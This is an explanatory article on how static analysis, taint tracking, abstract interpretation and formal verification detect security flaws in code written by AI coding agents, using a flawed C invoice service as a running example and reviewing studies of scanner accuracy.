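# Checking AI-Written Code for Security Flaws Before It Runs: Static Analysis, Formal Verification and the Specification Gap

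## What does checking code before it runs involve?

Checking code before it runs means looking for faults in a program before it has access to real data and machines. Programmers have always done some of this, mostly by reading each other's code and trying programs on test data. Two other techniques are more exact. Static analysis examines a program's text or compiled form for flaws without running it. Formal verification proves mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a program meets a stated requirement for every input the proof covers. Both techniques are decades old and were designed for code written by people.

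Much new code now comes from coding agents, which are language models that write, run and edit code over many steps with little human help. A developer describes in ordinary language what the software should do, and the agent drafts the change and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a project. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests in one month. The figure counts drafts, not lines of code, and Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that it is a minimum, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects.

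JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright and that they had written 27% by hand. Developers who work mainly in C and C++ reported writing the most by hand, 38%. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports a much lower share across a million repositories of critical open-source software, 10% of contributions in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October.

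Human reviewers have trouble keeping up with the code that AI agents produce. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms and found that adopting agents increased the lines of code written by 30%, but increased finished output by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. They trace the difference to code review, which took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

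It is also not safe to assume that the unread code is secure. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reported that Veracode, a security firm that sells code-scanning tools, tracked more than 100 models for a year and found that their security pass rate stayed at 56%. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave seven AI tools 81 Python tasks, each designed to invite a particular well-known flaw. All seven produced vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were high or critical in severity. Such tasks can't show how often everyday code is vulnerable, and the models date from 2024.

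A security flaw lets someone make a program do what its owner would forbid. How much harm it can do depends on the program's permissions. For example, a service that sends customers their invoices must be able to read every invoice, so a flaw in it can expose all of them, and the exposure can't be undone. AI agents also run code while they work, sometimes on a developer's machine where the code can access the developer's passwords. In both cases, checking the code after its first run may be too late.

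### An invoice service with three flaws

Suppose a company asks an agent for a small service in C that returns an invoice to a customer who has logged in. The agent writes this function:

```c
int get_invoice(struct db *db, struct request *req)
{
    char query[512];
    char record[256];

    snprintf(query, sizeof query,
             "SELECT body FROM invoices WHERE id = '%s'",
             req->invoice_id);

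    const char *row = db_fetch(db, query);
    if (row == NULL)
        return send_error(req, 404);

    strcpy(record, row);
    return send_reply(req, record);
}
```

The code works for an honest customer with a short invoice number. But `snprintf` builds the database query by putting whatever the customer sent as an invoice number between two quotation marks. If that text contains a quotation mark, it can close the quotation early, and the database will treat the rest as part of the command. The rest might add a condition that is true of every invoice in the table. Programmers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the usual language for database queries.

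Further down, `strcpy` copies the invoice into `record`, a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) of 256 bytes. It stops only when it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of a text in C, so an invoice longer than 255 characters causes a buffer overflow, in which `strcpy` writes past the end of `record` into neighbouring memory. Someone who controls the invoice's wording may be able to choose what is written there and so take over the program.

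The remaining flaw, called missing authorisation, is an absent check, so no single line contains it. The function never compares the invoice's owner with the customer requesting it, so anyone with an account can read anyone else's invoices by changing the invoice number.

All three flaws are common. MITRE, the US non-profit that catalogues such weaknesses, ranks them each year. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) lists SQL injection second, missing authorisation fourth (up from ninth a year earlier) and out-of-bounds writes, the category that includes the overflow, fifth.

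### What counts as a right answer

To call these things flaws is to hold some view of what the service ought to do. A specification is a precise, machine-readable statement of what a program must or must not do, and each flaw breaks a different one. The overflow breaks the rule that every write to `record` stays inside its 256 bytes. The injection breaks the rule that a customer's text never changes the structure of a query. The missing authorisation breaks a postcondition, the part of a specification that says what must be true when a function finishes:

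for every request *r* and invoice *i*, if the service returns *i* in answer to *r*, then owner(*i*) = caller(*r*).

The memory rule applies to almost any C program, and the query rule to almost any program that uses a database. The ownership rule is specific to this company's business. The same code would be correct if the table held a public price list, so no tool can infer the rule from the code alone. Someone has to supply it, and the rule they supply may differ from what the people who rely on the program want. This difference is called the specification gap.

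A check can produce a false positive, which is an alarm about safe code, or a false negative, which is a failure to report a flaw. Suppose a programmer repairs the injection and the database limits invoice text to 200 characters. The copy is now safe, because no invoice can overrun the buffer, but a tool that reads only the C code has no access to that limit and may still raise an alarm at `strcpy`. That alarm would be a false positive. Before the repair it would have been correct, since an injected query can make the database return longer text. An example of a false negative is a clean report on the original function from a tool with no rule about ownership.

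A lack of findings from a static analyser is hard to interpret, because the tool may not have checked for the flaw. Morkonda and colleagues ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, on their Python samples and got no findings for six of the twelve kinds of flaw they were looking for. CodeQL had no query for three of those six.

An analyser is sound if it misses no flaw of the kind it covers. One that is sound for memory errors must flag the original `strcpy`, but it need not flag the missing ownership check. A sound analyser can still raise false alarms, so a tool that flagged every program would be sound but useless. A proof checker, a small program that decides whether a proof is valid, is sound if it accepts no proof of a false statement.

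### Four ways to look

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs, preferably where it can do no damage, and compares the results with what should happen. A failed test is excellent evidence of a fault because it provides an input that triggers it, but a passed test covers only the inputs tried. If an invoice number can be any eight printable characters, there are 95⁸ possibilities, about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, and testing them all at a million a second would take some 210 years. The overflow also depends on the contents of the database, which adds still more cases. One test with a 300-character invoice would expose the overflow, and one that logs in as Alice and asks for Bob's invoice would expose the missing authorisation, but someone has to think of those tests.

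Static analysis needs no inputs because it examines the paths a program could take. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) describes how the usual tools follow the order of execution and the flow of data, and match what they find against known error patterns. Taint analysis is well suited to catching the injection because it tracks whether untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation unchecked. If a sound analyser reports nothing, the code has no flaw of the kind it covers. Many of the tools in daily use are unsound, so a clean result from them means only that no rule matched.

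Formal verification supports the strongest conclusion of the four, that the program meets its specification for every input covered. A proof that the copy stays inside `record` rules out the overflow, even for invoices nobody has thought of. It doesn't establish whether the program lets Alice read Bob's invoice, unless the specification includes the ownership rule.

Review by a person or another AI model is the least rigorous method, but unlike the others, it can catch that something is missing even when nobody wrote down that it was needed. For example, a reviewer who has worked on a billing system may well notice that `get_invoice` never checks who is calling. AI reviewers are already good at this kind of reading. Gnieciak and Szandala tested three language models and three static analysers on ten small C# projects containing 63 known flaws, and scored each by F1, a measure from 0 to 1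 that falls with missed flaws and false alarms. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.80, and the analysers between 0.26 and 0.55. The models scored higher because they found more of the flaws, though they also raised more false alarms and often gave the wrong line or column. These were 2025 models on projects of a few thousand characters, and newer models should do better. Still, a reviewer's approval is a judgement and can't rule out a class of flaw the way a proof can.

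### Rice's theorem and the choice it forces

No automatic tool that accepts every program can eliminate both false alarms and missed flaws, however well it is engineered. This follows from a theorem in Henry Gordon Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), which states that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". This means that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what programs do when they run for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. A tool can easily decide whether a file contains the word `strcpy`, but the theorem does apply to whether the copy ever overruns its buffer, because that is a question about behaviour.

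The overflow shows why. Suppose someone had a perfect overflow detector, one that always finishes and is always right. Take any program A and any input *i*, and build a new program T that does two things in order:

1. It runs A on *i* inside a simulator, so that A cannot touch T's own memory.
2. It writes one byte past the end of a buffer.

T overflows exactly when A halts on *i*, so a perfect detector could be used to determine whether A halts on *i*. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case, because one could then write a program that runs the decider on itself and does the opposite of the result. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. Rice's theorem, as he stated it, covers the results that programs compute, and this construction extends the point to events during a run, such as an overflow.

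The theorem still allows definite answers about many individual programs, including the invoice function. It also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but a single kilobyte can already be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states. That number has 2,467 digits, so no tool can check the states one at a time. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) conclude in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate.

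A tool that accepts every C program, always finishes, and answers either "safe" or "flawed" must be wrong about at least one program. Its designers can choose only whether it misses flaws or raises false alarms. If it raises an alarm only on strong evidence, developers will take its alarms seriously, but some overflows will get through. A tool that instead flags every copy unless it can establish that the text fits will miss no overflows, but it will raise false alarms, including one on the repaired service with its 200-character limit. Allowing the answer "don't know" leaves the same choice to the team using the tool, which accepts false alarms if it blocks such code and missed flaws if it ships it.

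There are two ways out, and both change the problem being solved. The first is to stop accepting every program. The company could ban `strcpy` and require queries to use an interface that sends the customer's text to the database separately from the command. A tool can decide whether code follows such rules by examining its text. Programming languages that insert a length check at every write apply the same idea more broadly. Some safe programs break the rules, including the 200-character version, but programmers know the rules in advance and can write code that follows them.

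The other approach is to require a proof. No general procedure can find a proof for every program, but checking a supplied proof is mechanical because the checker only has to confirm a finite list of steps. The author must therefore submit a proof that the copy never overruns the buffer along with the code, and the company rejects any code that arrives without one. The proof covers only the property it is about. Neither approach will prevent Alice from reading Bob's invoices unless someone has specified that she may not.

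## How does static analysis find security flaws?

No analyser can be right about every program, so each one works with an approximation of what the program does. The analysers that need the least computation look only at how the code is written and ignore its behaviour. Others use more computation to trace data from function to function, or to work out the range of values each variable could hold.

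### Pattern rules

A compiler first turns a program's text into a syntax tree, in which each expression is a node with its parts below it. The invoice function's call to `snprintf` is one node, with the name `snprintf` and the call's arguments below it. The tree leaves out spacing and comments, so layout is less likely to cause mistakes in a rule that searches the tree than in a plain text search.

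Bandit, a free scanner for Python, builds such a tree for each file and runs small checks on the nodes. Bandit's *B608* describes a check for text that resembles an SQL command and that the program assembles from pieces. The check reports such text with low confidence, or medium confidence if the text goes directly into a standard Python call that sends commands to a database. Semgrep, a scanner for many languages, lets people write their own rules as code fragments with blanks. According to Semgrep's *Stop grepping code*, the tool parses the fragment the same way as the source code, then looks for places where the two trees match.

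A rule for the invoice service could flag any `snprintf` call whose template starts with `SELECT` and contains `%s`. It would find the injection, but it would also flag a repaired version that makes the customer's text harmless a few lines earlier, because the line that builds the query looks the same. The rule would miss the injection if the agent had built the query with a different function.

Such rules are quick to write and run, but many weaknesses don't follow a recognisable code pattern. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) found that Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs on one benchmark of AI-written Python.

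### Taint analysis on the invoice query

CodeQL stores a program as a database and searches it with queries. Many of its security queries use a data flow graph. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* describes the nodes as the parts of a program that carry values when it runs, and an arrow from one node to another as a sign that a value may pass that way. Ordinary data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. Taint tracking adds arrows for steps that make a new value out of an old one, so if `x` is untrusted, `y` is untrusted too after `y = x + 1`. CodeQL needs these extra arrows to find the injection, because the program's query is a new piece of text that contains the invoice number.

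A taint rule has three main parts: a source, where untrusted data enters; a sink, an operation that is dangerous to perform on such data; and a sanitiser, a step that makes the data safe. Semgrep reports a finding whenever data gets from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitiser. For the invoice function, the source is `req->invoice_id` and the sink is the second argument of `db_fetch`. A suitable sanitiser would be `mysql_real_escape_string`, a library function that neutralises quotation marks and other special characters.

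The analyser starts with an empty set of tainted places and applies its rules over and over:

| Round | Newly tainted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `req->invoice_id` | It is a source |
| 2 | `query` | `snprintf` copies the invoice number into it |
| 3 | second argument of `db_fetch` | The function passes `query` there |
| 4 | nothing | The analysis stops |

The sink is in the set, so the analyser raises an alarm and prints the path from the source. In symbols, if *S* is the set of sources, *B* the set of sanitised places and *T*ₖ the tainted set after round *k*, then

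*T*₀ = ∅ and *T*ₖ₊₁ = *S* ∪ { *y* ∉ *B* : there is an arrow *x* → *y* with *x* ∈ *T*ₖ }.

The process must end because the set never shrinks and a program has finitely many places. The result is the least fixed point, the smallest set that another round leaves unchanged. GitHub describes CodeQL's evaluation of recursive queries this way.

A single pass from top to bottom can miss tainted variables when a program contains loops. Suppose the body of a loop is `a = b; b = c; c = input;`, where `input` is untrusted. The first pass marks only `c` as tainted, the second adds `b`, and the third adds `a`.

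Suppose the agent repairs the function by passing the invoice number through `mysql_real_escape_string` and building the query from the result. GitHub's *Customizing library models for C and C++* shows how CodeQL marks the output of `mysql_real_escape_string` as a barrier, its word for a sanitiser. CodeQL stops tracking the taint there and no longer raises the alarm. The barrier applies only to SQL injection, so the escaped text still counts as tainted for other kinds of flaw.

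### What happens when a model is missing

The second round in the table depends on the fact that `snprintf` copies its later arguments into its first. This fact is not in the company's code, so the analyser gets it from a model, which is a short description of what a library function does with data. Suppose the agent had instead built the query with `build_query`, a function from an in-house library that developers receive only in compiled form. Without a model of `build_query`, the graph has no arrow from the invoice number to `query`. The second round adds nothing, the analysis stops, and the tool reports no findings even though the code is still vulnerable.

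One line in a configuration file would fix this by stating that taint passes from one argument of `build_query` to another. But someone has to notice that the line is needed, and a clean report gives them no reason to look. Even common functions may need a model. Semgrep uses `strcpy` as its example of a function whose effect on taint a rule's author can specify. The analyser will also miss the flaw if a source or sink is missing. `db_fetch` is the company's own function, so if the analyser can't read its code, someone must declare it a sink.

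The tool's models can also be wrong. Escaping special characters protects a query only if the customer's text sits between quotation marks. If the agent had left the quotation marks out of the template, an attacker could add a condition without using any special characters, and a rule that treats all escaped text as safe would miss the flaw. Someone must also decide which data is untrusted. In the languages where CodeQL offers a choice, GitHub by default treats data from the network as untrusted but not data read from a database, even though an attacker may have written that data.

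*QLCoder* (2025) indicates how much static analysis depends on its rules and models. CodeQL's standard queries found 20% of 130 known vulnerabilities. A system that wrote a separate CodeQL query for each vulnerability succeeded for 53% of those it attempted. The system had an easier task because it knew which flaw to look for, but the result suggests that CodeQL can trace many flaws that its standard queries miss.

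Broader rules also raise more false alarms. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran CodeQL releases from 2021 to 2026 on flawed C and C++ code and on the repaired versions. The share of flawed cases that CodeQL flagged rose from 7% to 21%, but the share of repaired cases it flagged rose too. The newest release found 1,356 more flawed cases than the oldest and raised 1,376 more false alarms, so it was no better at telling flawed code from repaired code.

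### Abstract interpretation

Taint analysis shows where data can go, but whether the invoice overflows its buffer depends on how long the text is. Abstract interpretation can handle such quantities. It analyses a program using descriptions of values, often ranges, instead of the values themselves. If one number lies in [1, 10] and another in [−5, 7], the analyser can work out that their sum lies in [−4, 17] without trying any particular pair.

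Consider a loop that fills the 256-byte buffer `record` with spaces:

```c
int i = 0;
while (i < 256) {
    record[i] = ' ';
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The analyser needs a range for `i` at the top of the loop that covers every time round. It starts with [0, 0]. After one trip through the body `i` may be 1, so the range becomes [0, 1], and after another it becomes [0, 2]. Continuing like this would take hundreds of rounds here, and in some loops it would never end. Analysers therefore use widening, which moves a growing bound outwards in a jump. Møller and Schwartzbach describe a version that jumps to the next constant appearing in the program, which here is 256:

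| Round | Range of `i` at the top of the loop |
|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] |
| 2 | [0, 1] |
| 3 | [0, 256] |
| 4 | [0, 256], unchanged, so the analysis stops |

The body runs only when `i` is below 256, so the range of `i` at the write is [0, 255]. All of those positions are inside `record`. The analyser has proved in four rounds that this loop can't overflow.

The proof works because every step over-approximates. A range may include values the variable never takes, but never leaves out one it does take. If the whole range fits inside the buffer, the real values must fit too, so the analysis is sound.

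Over-approximation also causes false alarms. Suppose the agent adds a second counter, `n`, which starts at 0 and goes up by 1 on every trip, and writes to `record[n]` instead of `record[i]`. The program behaves as before, because `n` and `i` are always equal. But the analyser keeps a separate range for each variable and has no record that they are equal. The loop's condition limits only `i`, so the range of `n` grows to [0, ∞]. That range includes positions outside the buffer, so the analyser raises an alarm about a safe write.

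A more precise analysis could record the difference between the two counters, which is always 0, and the false alarm would disappear. But tracking relations between variables takes more time and memory, and some other safe program will always depend on a relation the analyser doesn't track.

### Why most security scanners are unsound

Many programs contain features that are hard for static analysis to approximate. In Java, a program can use reflection to choose a class or method based on text it receives while running. In JavaScript, `eval` runs text as code. In C, the language of the invoice service, a program can compute a pointer by arithmetic, and two pointers may refer to the same memory, so a write through one changes what the program reads through the other.

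A sound analyser could handle `eval` by assuming that it might do anything. The analyser would then have to treat every variable as if it could hold any value, and it would raise alarms about most of the code that follows. Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, point out that this destroys speed as well as precision, because the analyser has to compute and store enormous sets of possibilities. The ten authors, all specialists in program analysis, knew of no realistic whole-program analyser that did not make deliberately unsound choices.

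Livshits and colleagues proposed the word "soundy" for an analysis that over-approximates most of a language but deliberately ignores a few specific features that experts know about. A soundy analyser for JavaScript may treat `eval` as if it did nothing, unless it can work out in advance what text `eval` will run. But programs use these features all the time. Few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`, and an analyser that ignores reflection may leave out most of a large Java program. They therefore asked researchers to state which features their tools ignore and to measure the effect.

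Semgrep's *data flow overview* gives no guarantee of soundness and tells users to expect both false positives and false negatives. It also warns that the tool ignores constructs it does not support and continues the analysis.

Livshits and colleagues also argue that most uses of static analysis, including security analysis, can tolerate unsoundness. That is reasonable when a scanner supplements other review, since every flaw it finds is one fewer for an attacker to exploit. The argument is less convincing when a team relies on a clean report to run code that nobody has read, because an unsound tool can miss flaws.

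### Sound analysis in aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers need that promise. Chapman's *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software* quotes the avionics guidance document DO-333, under which an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound. The best-known tool of this kind is Astrée, which uses abstract interpretation to look for run-time errors in C, such as division by zero and writes outside an array. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 the tool proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. Analyzing the program's 132,000 lines took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC.

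Astrée achieved this by handling only a narrow range of programs. École Normale Supérieure describes it as a tool for C programs that do not use recursion or request memory while running. Its developers also built in knowledge of the mathematics of control software. They say a general-purpose sound analyser typically raises false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

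Reaching zero alarms takes work from the users too. Delmas and Souyris describe in *Astrée* how their team at Airbus analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines. The first run produced 467 alarms. The engineers traced some to a small routine in which the analyser widened its ranges too often, and Astrée's developers added an option to widen them less often. This cut the alarms to 327, and the engineers went on to the next cause.

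Even alarms that look harmless need checking, because after raising an alarm, Astrée continues its analysis as if the error had not happened, and so may not report other errors that the first would cause. Delmas and Souyris give the example of a write that may fall outside an array, followed by a division by `x`, which the program has set to 1. Astrée warns about the write but not the division. If the write does fall outside the array, however, it may change `x` to 0 and cause a division by zero.

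The engineers also supplied facts about the outside world, such as the range of each sensor reading. The company with the invoice service could likewise declare that the database never returns more than 200 characters. This would remove the false alarm at `strcpy`, but the proof would hold only if the declaration is true. The rest of the service would be harder to analyze, since web services usually request memory constantly and rely on large libraries. Even if Astrée proved that the service had no run-time errors, it could still be vulnerable to SQL injection.

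### Type systems as a check that is always on

Rust, a programming language often used in place of C, has a built-in sound check for certain memory errors. Its type system tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and how long each reference to it remains valid. If the program might use memory after releasing it, it won't compile. A developer doesn't have to install a scanner or choose rules, and a coding agent can't run its program until it has dealt with the error.

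Rust avoids much of the difficulty of analysing whole programs because its compiler checks one function at a time. Every function must declare the types of its inputs and outputs, and the compiler uses those declarations when it checks the function's callers. The declarations serve the same purpose as library models in taint analysis, but a program with a missing declaration doesn't compile. However, the compiler rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite.

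Some of Rust's protection happens at run time. When the compiler can't tell whether a position lies inside an array, the program checks it while running and stops if it doesn't. A long invoice might therefore crash a Rust version of the service, but it couldn't overwrite neighbouring memory. Rust also allows blocks marked `unsafe`, in which programmers can use pointers that the compiler doesn't check. A mistake in such a block can cause the memory errors that Rust otherwise prevents, though the marking shows reviewers where to look. Other type systems guarantee less. Livshits and colleagues note that TypeScript's is unsound but still very useful in large projects.

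Memory safety does not prevent injection. GitHub's *Database query built from user-controlled sources* describes a CodeQL query that looks for SQL injection in programs written in Rust, a memory-safe language. Types can also help prevent injection if a library's designer uses them to require customer text to be passed separately from the command. An agent that tried to paste the invoice number into the command would then get a compiler error.

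### Rules that depend on the application

Møller and Schwartzbach observe that the most successful error-finding tools look for generic properties, such as whether a program stays within the bounds of its arrays. Toolmakers can write those rules once for everyone, but the company has to supply the invoice service's ownership rule.

Suppose the agent has fixed both the query and the copy, and Alice asks for Bob's invoice. The invoice number reaches the database safely, and the service sends her the invoice that the database returns. The data takes the same path as when she asks for her own invoice. Every arrow in the data flow graph is expected, and every value is within its range. Lunghi and colleagues therefore list missing authorisation checks among the flaws that pattern-based rules can't detect.

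A company that knows its invoices are private can write its own rule for Semgrep or CodeQL to enforce, such as requiring every function that fetches an invoice to call `check_owner` first. But the rule only checks that the call is there, so the code passes even if `check_owner` compares the wrong two fields or lets every employee of a customer's firm see a bill that only the accountant should see.

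Static analysis tools also raise false alarms when they lack information about the application. For example, one Semgrep rule flags Python servers that accept connections on every network address. That setting is often a mistake, but the instructions required it in a set of tasks that Lunghi and colleagues used.

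## How well do static analysers judge code written by language models?

Measuring a static analyser's accuracy requires another way to find out which programs are flawed. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) used human reviewers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote ten Python programs for each of 108 tasks, criticising and revising its own drafts. Each task carries a risk of one particular flaw from MITRE's top 25. One trained reviewer checked all 1,080 programs for the relevant flaw, and a second independently checked 108 of them and nearly always agreed. By these labels, 61% of the programs were secure.

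Semgrep passed 60% of the same programs and CodeQL passed 80%. Semgrep's total looks almost perfect, but that is a coincidence. Firouzi and Ghafari also give each tool's recall, the share of flawed programs that it flags, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. CodeQL had a recall of 34% and a precision of 67%, and Semgrep 54% and 52%. For every 100 programs, of which 39 are flawed, this works out roughly as follows:

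| Tool | Flawed and flagged | Secure but flagged | Flawed but passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 13 | 7 | 26 |
| Semgrep | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm only when both agree | 12 | 4 | 27 |

Semgrep is wrong about more than a third of the programs, but its 19 false alarms and 18 misses nearly cancel out, so it flags about as many programs as are actually flawed. CodeQL raises fewer false alarms but misses two flawed programs for each one it catches. A program had a 39% chance of containing the flaw before any scan, and still had about a 32% chance after a clean report from CodeQL or 30% after one from Semgrep.

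Firouzi and Ghafari report that Semgrep's verdicts matched the reviewers' on 65% of programs and CodeQL's on 61%. A tool that approved every program would also have scored 61%. CodeQL's recall and precision imply a match closer to 68%, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent, but either way the tools do little better than approving everything.

One flaw that both tools missed was in code that redirects visitors to another web page. The code used a text pattern to allow only addresses at `example.com`, but it never checked which site an address led to, so an attacker could write one that fitted the pattern and led elsewhere. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure. When the researchers named the risk, it found and fixed the problem.

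The labels cover only the flaw that each task is likely to produce, so nobody checked whether a tool's warnings about anything else in the same program were right. The programs are also short, and newer models may make different mistakes.

Lunghi and colleagues tested programs by attacking them. On BaxBench, a set of tasks that ask for small web applications, they ran the finished applications and tried known exploits. Of the working applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a recent Chinese model, 41.0% were exploitable. Among those that Semgrep or Bandit had flagged, the share was 38.6%, so flagged applications were no more likely to be exploitable than working applications overall. On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions, the tools flagged between 80% and 94% of the insecure programs, depending on the model that wrote the code. But they also flagged between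 76% and 90% of all working programs, and between 39% and 52% of the programs they flagged were secure.

### Programs that pass the scan and fail under attack

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python programs from three public collections and studied only the 654 with no findings. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, read those programs and named 394 suspected flaws in 235 of them. For each suspected flaw, a second agent built on the same model wrote an attack and ran it in an isolated container. It did this five times, and a flaw counted as confirmed if at least three runs succeeded.

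The agent confirmed 120 flaws in 83 programs, or 12.7% of those with a clean report. Including partial successes, the total is 95 programs, or 14.5%. The scan took 77 seconds, while the rest took nearly 29 hours and used about 96 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

These percentages may be too low for the programs in the study, because the agent attacked only the flaws the model had already suspected, and the containers had no network access, which some attacks need. But they are probably too high for everyday code, because 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs for testing coding agents. In SecurityEval, the collection closest to ordinary programming tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws.

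Another weakness is that the same model both raised the suspicions and tested them, and no person checked the verdicts. The agent confirmed all 29 suspected cases of weak random numbers, which are dangerous when a program uses them for passwords or keys. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that confirming such a flaw often meant only showing that the generator was not cryptographic, which both agents could see from the same line of code. The largest group of confirmed flaws, 27, let an attacker make a program use too much memory or time. That is often less serious than taking over a machine, and the agent confirmed none of the suspected code injection flaws.

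### A solver as the judge

Blain and Noiseux (2026) report a much higher figure in *Broken by Default*. They gave seven models 500 programming requests each, covering memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and the handling of user input, and analysed the 3,500 resulting programs with a pipeline called COBALT. It flagged 55.8% of the programs, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

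COBALT first searches the code for suspicious patterns. It then expresses some of them as logical formulas for Z3, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula about numbers, arrays and the like can be satisfied. If a formula can be satisfied, Z3 supplies values that satisfy it. Blain and Noiseux call the 1,055 findings with such values "formally proven". COBALT's other findings are based only on patterns.

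Their main example is a line of C that reserves memory for `n` whole numbers:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes, so the program asks for 4*n* bytes. A 32-bit calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 2³². COBALT asks Z3 whether there is an *n* for which

4*n* mod 2³² < *n*.

Z3 can return *n* = 2³⁰ + 1. Then 4*n* is 2³² + 4, the remainder modulo 2³² is 4, and the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion numbers. When it stores the second number, it writes outside the buffer.

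The arithmetic is right, but "proven" overstates what it shows about the program. The formula lets *n* be any 32-bit number, so it has a solution whatever the rest of the program does, even if the program has already rejected every *n* above 1,000 and the overflow can't happen. Identifying dangerous programs therefore depends on the pattern search. On a 64-bit machine, C normally does this multiplication in 64 bits, so the same *n* causes no overflow.

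Blain and Noiseux offer some evidence that doesn't depend on the solver. They wrote attacks for seven findings they had chosen, and six worked, including attacks on four memory errors and an SQL injection flaw. They also showed 89 of the programs with solver-backed findings to the models that had written them, and the models called 70 vulnerable. But seven hand-picked cases can't establish an error rate for thousands of findings, and the study reports no test of how often the models would call safe code vulnerable.

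The comparison with other tools used an earlier set of 250 programs from five models. COBALT flagged 162 of these, and Z3 supplied values for 90 of them. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 19 of the 250. Cppcheck and the Clang Static Analyzer, two well-known tools for C, flagged none of the 87 C programs, and FlawFinder, which looks for risky function calls, flagged four. CodeQL flagged none of the 90 programs with Z3 values. Together, the six tools missed 88 of those 90 and flagged the other two for a risky text function, not for the arithmetic.

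Blain is the founder of Cobalt AI and Noiseux its co-founder, and the study uses their own pipeline, COBALT, to determine which programs count as vulnerable. Because the scoring treats COBALT's results as correct, any false alarm it raises counts both as a flaw in the model's code and as a miss by the rival tools. COBALT flagged 55.8% of the programs, all written for requests chosen for their security risks, but the true share of flawed programs could be well below that. The narrower finding that the common tools did not flag unguarded multiplication in memory requests is easier to believe. How many of those cases were real misses depends on how large *n* could get in each program.

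*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a report from the security consultancy IOActive, tested 27 AI systems on 730 requests and scored the code with 72 detectors that the firm had built. The detectors rated the code completely secure against some memory errors, such as releasing the same memory twice, whereas COBALT flagged 67% of programs in its memory allocation group. Both results could be right, because the studies used different requests and mostly different models, but neither study compares its detectors with independent labels across its whole set of programs.

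Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, ran several scanners on the same C and C++ code from ten older models. CodeQL reported 37 different kinds of weakness, Snyk Code reported 10 and Meta's CodeShield reported 3. The researchers then had the models write the programs again with an instruction that stressed security. CodeQL's count fell to 29, but Snyk Code's rose to 12, so whether the instruction appeared to help depended on the scanner.

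### Why a scanner cannot grade its own results

The best-known series of scores has the same problem. In Veracode's tests, described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), models complete 80 functions in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, each with a safe and an unsafe solution. Veracode runs its own commercial scanner on the code, and a program passes if the scanner doesn't detect the flaw. The average pass rate was 55% in spring and 56% in July's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), where the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 68%.

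A pass rate of 56% means that the scanner flagged 44% of the programs. How many were flawed depends on the scanner's errors. Let *p* be the share of programs that are flawed, *r* the share of flawed programs that the scanner flags and *f* the share of safe programs that it flags. Then

share flagged = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and so *p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

If Veracode's scanner catches 90% of flawed programs and flags 5% of safe ones, its result of 44% flagged means that 46% were flawed, which is close to the reported figure. If it catches 80% and flags 30% of safe programs, only 28% were flawed. With Semgrep's error rates from the comparison by Firouzi and Ghafari, the share would be 55%. Veracode's description of its method doesn't give either rate for its scanner. The rates can't be estimated from its score either, because the score is based on the scanner's own verdicts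 about which programs are flawed.

A series like this is better for tracking changes in security than for measuring its absolute level. If the scanner's error rates stay the same, a flat line over several generations of models suggests that their code has not become safer on these tasks. But the error rates can change with the models. A newer model might put its database query in a helper function that the scanner can't follow, so a flawed program would pass. It might also write a sound check that the scanner doesn't recognise, so a safe program would fail.

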